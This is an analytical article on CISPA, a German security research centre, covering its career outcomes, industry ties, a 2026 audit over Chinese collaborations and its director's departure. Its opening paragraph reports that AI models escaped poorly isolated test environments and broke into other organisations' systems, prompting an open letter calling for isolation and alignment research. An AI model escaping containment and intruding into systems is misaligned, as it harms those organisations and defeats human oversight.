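Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer of CISPA have publicly asked for research on both isolating AI models and aligning them. They are among the 420 signatories of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October after AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The signatories want developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default and to report containment failures to a new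 international body. They also want more alignment research, because isolation becomes harder once a model needs internet access to be useful. Building better isolation is ordinary security work and suits CISPA's existing groups, while predicting what a model will do without an attacker is further from most of what they have done so far.

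## Former researchers, industry partners and the 2026 audit

A research centre also influences its field through the people it trains. A doctoral student who learns to attack models in Saarbrücken may later defend them at a company or teach the same methods at a university. You could measure this influence by listing everyone who completed a doctorate or postdoc in CISPA's machine learning groups and recording what each was doing a few years later.

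A list of well-known former members can't replace a full list, because successful researchers are the easiest to find through their websites and publications. Suppose a centre has trained 60 people, and eight of them are now professors or work at famous AI companies. A list compiled from websites might contain only those eight and give the impression that everyone reached such a position, when only 13 percent did. The other 52 may also have good jobs, but in places where nobody publishes. Without a full list for CISPA, any split between companies and universities would be a guess, and its former students' careers are not yet evidence for or against the centre.

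The moves of senior scientists are better documented, but they mainly show whom CISPA can recruit. Fritz, Dziedzic and Holz had all finished their training before they joined, so their later success is weak evidence of how well CISPA trains people.

Kevin Streit began his career locally, with a doctorate under Andreas Zeller, a CISPA faculty member, and Sebastian Hack, a professor at Saarland University. According to CISPA's *Management*, he then worked briefly in start-ups, became the centre's administrative manager in 2016 and has been its chief operating officer since November 2021.

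### Joint papers, paid research and start-ups

A joint paper with a company may involve no contract. Boenisch and Dziedzic's membership inference study with Google DeepMind is the clearest example at a frontier AI laboratory, one of the companies that build the most capable models. A university group could hardly have afforded an experiment on that scale. The paper is good evidence that DeepMind researchers found the two worth working with, but it doesn't commit either institution to anything further.

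Research paid for by companies is rarer. CISPA lists technology transfer and cooperation with business among its purposes in the Lobbyregister (2026), but Apple's money in 2025 equalled only about half a percent of the centre's base funding. Apple supports Burkholz's language model project, which isn't security research. On these figures, companies have little financial influence over what CISPA studies.

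In September 2025, CISPA announced through the press-release service Presseportal that Kertos had raised €14 million. Kertos was the first start-up from CISPA's incubator, its support programme for new companies, to raise growth funding. The money goes to Kertos rather than CISPA, and the investment isn't evidence that Kertos sells anything based on CISPA's machine learning research. Later that month, CISPA and the Technical University of Munich extended their existing cooperation to technology transfer and start-ups.

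CISPA doesn't appear to have a formal research agreement with any frontier AI laboratory, though it has received a small donation from OpenAI and produced a paper with Google DeepMind. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, but CISPA does publicise its formal partnerships. Its agreement with the Technical University of Munich includes professorships in cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, whose holders also teach at the university, according to the science news service idw. In February 2026 CISPA signed a memorandum of understanding with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and military leaders. CISPA (2026) said the aim was to strengthen exchange between research and security policy.

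### The concerns about China

Germany's security agencies had apparently told the federal research ministry by 2023 that they had continuing concerns about CISPA. In *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (2026), a set of written questions, Asar, Lübcke and other Green members of the Bundestag infer this from an answer the ministry gave in parliament. The ministry reportedly responded by demanding a research security strategy, a plan for keeping sensitive work out of the wrong hands. CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board roughly three years later, on 10 June 2026. The ministry wanted it implemented immediately, with concrete milestones by the board's next meeting.

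Despite the delay, the ministry held out the prospect of more money on 2 June, eight days before the board saw the strategy. The permanent increase would be about €45 million a year, equal to 80 percent of the centre's base funding in 2025. Asar and colleagues asked whether the ministry knew at the time that, according to press reports, the security agencies still had fundamental concerns. CISPA also received its top grade from the Helmholtz Association's panel during these three years, in June 2025, so an excellent scientific review did not show that the agencies were satisfied.

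The allegations became public on 18 June 2026, when the business newspaper Handelsblatt reported on CISPA's joint projects, publications and guest stays with Chinese institutions. According to Löw's *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor* (2026), the newspaper described the cooperation as worryingly close and said that sensitive data and know-how on AI and cybersecurity might have reached China through it. Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026) added the allegation that some CISPA researchers had ties to Chinese universities linked to the military.

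Handelsblatt also reported that 18 of the 19 members of a research group on IT security, privacy and AI were of Chinese origin, and that all members of another group, on machine learning and privacy, were Chinese scientists. It noted that a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services when required. Members of the far-right AfD gave the same figures in a set of questions, *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), but they took them from a news report in Die Zeit, so the repetition isn't independent confirmation.

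If the figures are right, recruitment into the two groups was very concentrated, and Asar and colleagues reasonably asked what selection procedure had produced this. A group that recruits largely through its members' own contacts could end up this way without anyone intending it. It would still depend heavily on a few universities for its staff, and a manager responsible for security should have noticed.

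The figures don't show what the members could access or whether anybody passed anything on. The law refers to Chinese citizens, and not everyone "of Chinese origin" is one. A legal duty to help an intelligence service also isn't evidence that the service ever asked for help. Most of what these groups produce is meant for publication, so anyone can read it, including people in Beijing. The risk lies in material that isn't public, such as a flaw that a manufacturer hasn't fixed yet, or data that a company or public agency has supplied in confidence.

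Answers to the questions Asar and colleagues put to the government would be more informative than anybody's origin. They asked whether money from Chinese state research programmes had reached CISPA, and on what terms. They asked how many researchers held grants from the China Scholarship Council, a state body whose statutes, they wrote, require loyalty to the state. They also asked whether anyone had checked joint papers on subjects such as backdoors and firmware flaws against export control law before publication, and whether CISPA had worked for the German armed forces' cyber command. On 17 September the government declined to give details while the audit was under way, according to the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026).

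### The special audit

CISPA's shareholders, the federal government and Saarland, commissioned the audit on 22 June 2026, four days after the Handelsblatt report. They also paused the cooperation with China and released Backes from his operational duties until the audit was complete. The release was a precaution, not a finding against him, and CISPA said it was meant to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest. Backes formally remained scientific director, supported the step and welcomed the audit.

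A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG carried out the audit, which cost the federal government about €1.7 million, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026). CISPA received the results on 22 September. The report is 400 pages long. The research minister, Dorothee Bär, told the Bundestag's research committee that the law required the government to classify the full version as confidential. Public knowledge of the report comes from her account and from journalists.

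The auditors concluded that CISPA had protected data and trade secrets inadequately, and that it had cooperated and published with "risky" people and institutions from China. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) quotes an even harsher judgement reported by the journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, that the centre's organisation and technical measures were "in no way" adequate to stop trade secrets from going abroad without authorisation.

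KPMG could neither confirm nor rule out that security-relevant knowledge had leaked to China, which was the main question. Löw reports that the data available at CISPA didn't allow a reliable answer. But the auditors found that the ways into the research network had made a leak possible at any time, and Bär said that, figuratively speaking, the centre's doors had stood wide open.

This result doesn't clear CISPA. Finding nothing suspicious in complete records of who copied what would have been real evidence against a leak. The centre's records were too poor to show whether one happened, so the lack of proof hardly changes how likely a leak was. Equally, the opportunity for a leak isn't evidence that one happened. The poor records are themselves a failing, and an embarrassing one for a national centre for information security, because logging access is among the most basic precautions it would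 recommend to others.

"Risky" is harder to judge from outside because the names and the criteria are secret. It could describe a university that develops weapons for the Chinese military, or one that merely appears on a cautious list. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of CISPA's partnerships were mistakes when it entered them and how many only look that way now.

### Backes's departure and the reform

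CISPA and Backes parted by mutual agreement after the audit, and Rhein-Zeitung reported his departure on 24 September. Backes replied on LinkedIn that exchanging information within collaborations that scientists deliberately enter is the main goal of science, "a feature, not a bug", and not a violation.

He is right about joint papers, which exist to spread knowledge. His reply answers most of the criticism of CISPA researchers for publishing with Chinese colleagues, but not the criticism of the network. A company that entrusts CISPA with a trade secret hasn't agreed to share it with the centre's other partners, and open science doesn't require a research network that outsiders could get into. The China specialist Alicia Hennig, whom Henschel and colleagues also quote, thinks academics in general have been slow to deal with geopolitical risks because the ideal of open science still dominates.

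The federal government and Saarland are now reorganising the centre. Markus Weißkopf of the trade publication Research.Table expects power to shift from CISPA's management to its shareholders, and so to politicians. Bär has announced that her ministry will itself fill its seat on the supervisory board again.

Closer supervision is a natural response to the auditors' findings, but it gives more power to a ministry that shares responsibility for the failure. If Asar and colleagues have read the ministry's answer correctly, the ministry knew of the concerns for about three years, accepted a long wait for a strategy and offered a large funding increase before it had seen one. They asked whether KPMG's mandate covered the ministry's supervision of the centre. This matters because the shareholders commissioned the audit, and an audit of the centre alone would leave out the ministry's part in the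 failure.

The consequences go beyond Saarbrücken. Handelsblatt reported in July on other leading German researchers with sensitive contacts in China. After the audit, politicians from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security, according to *Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026). A "ten-point plan to strengthen research security", which the government hasn't published, has also been circulating. Wiarda calls the plan, in its present form, an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations. He also thinks it contradicts the May 2025 advice of the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments. If he has described the plan fairly, uninvolved institutes would lose some of their freedom because one centre neglected its network.

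Secrecy makes both the audit and the plan difficult to debate. Ronzheimer (2026) reported in the taz article *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* that the research committee discussed the CISPA case again behind closed doors on 7 October, and that the opposition objected. There is good reason to keep some of the report secret, because describing a network's weak points also helps attackers. That reason is much weaker for the criteria the auditors used to judge a partner risky, and other institutes would need those criteria to avoid the same mistakes.

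In mid-November 2026, CISPA's management page listed Streit as the only member of the executive board and still showed no new scientific director. The centre's notice of Backes's departure doesn't mention the two research groups or the paused cooperation with China. Bär has said that further consequences will follow once her ministry has evaluated the report. CISPA is still recruiting faculty in trustworthy AI, though applicants don't know who will lead the centre.
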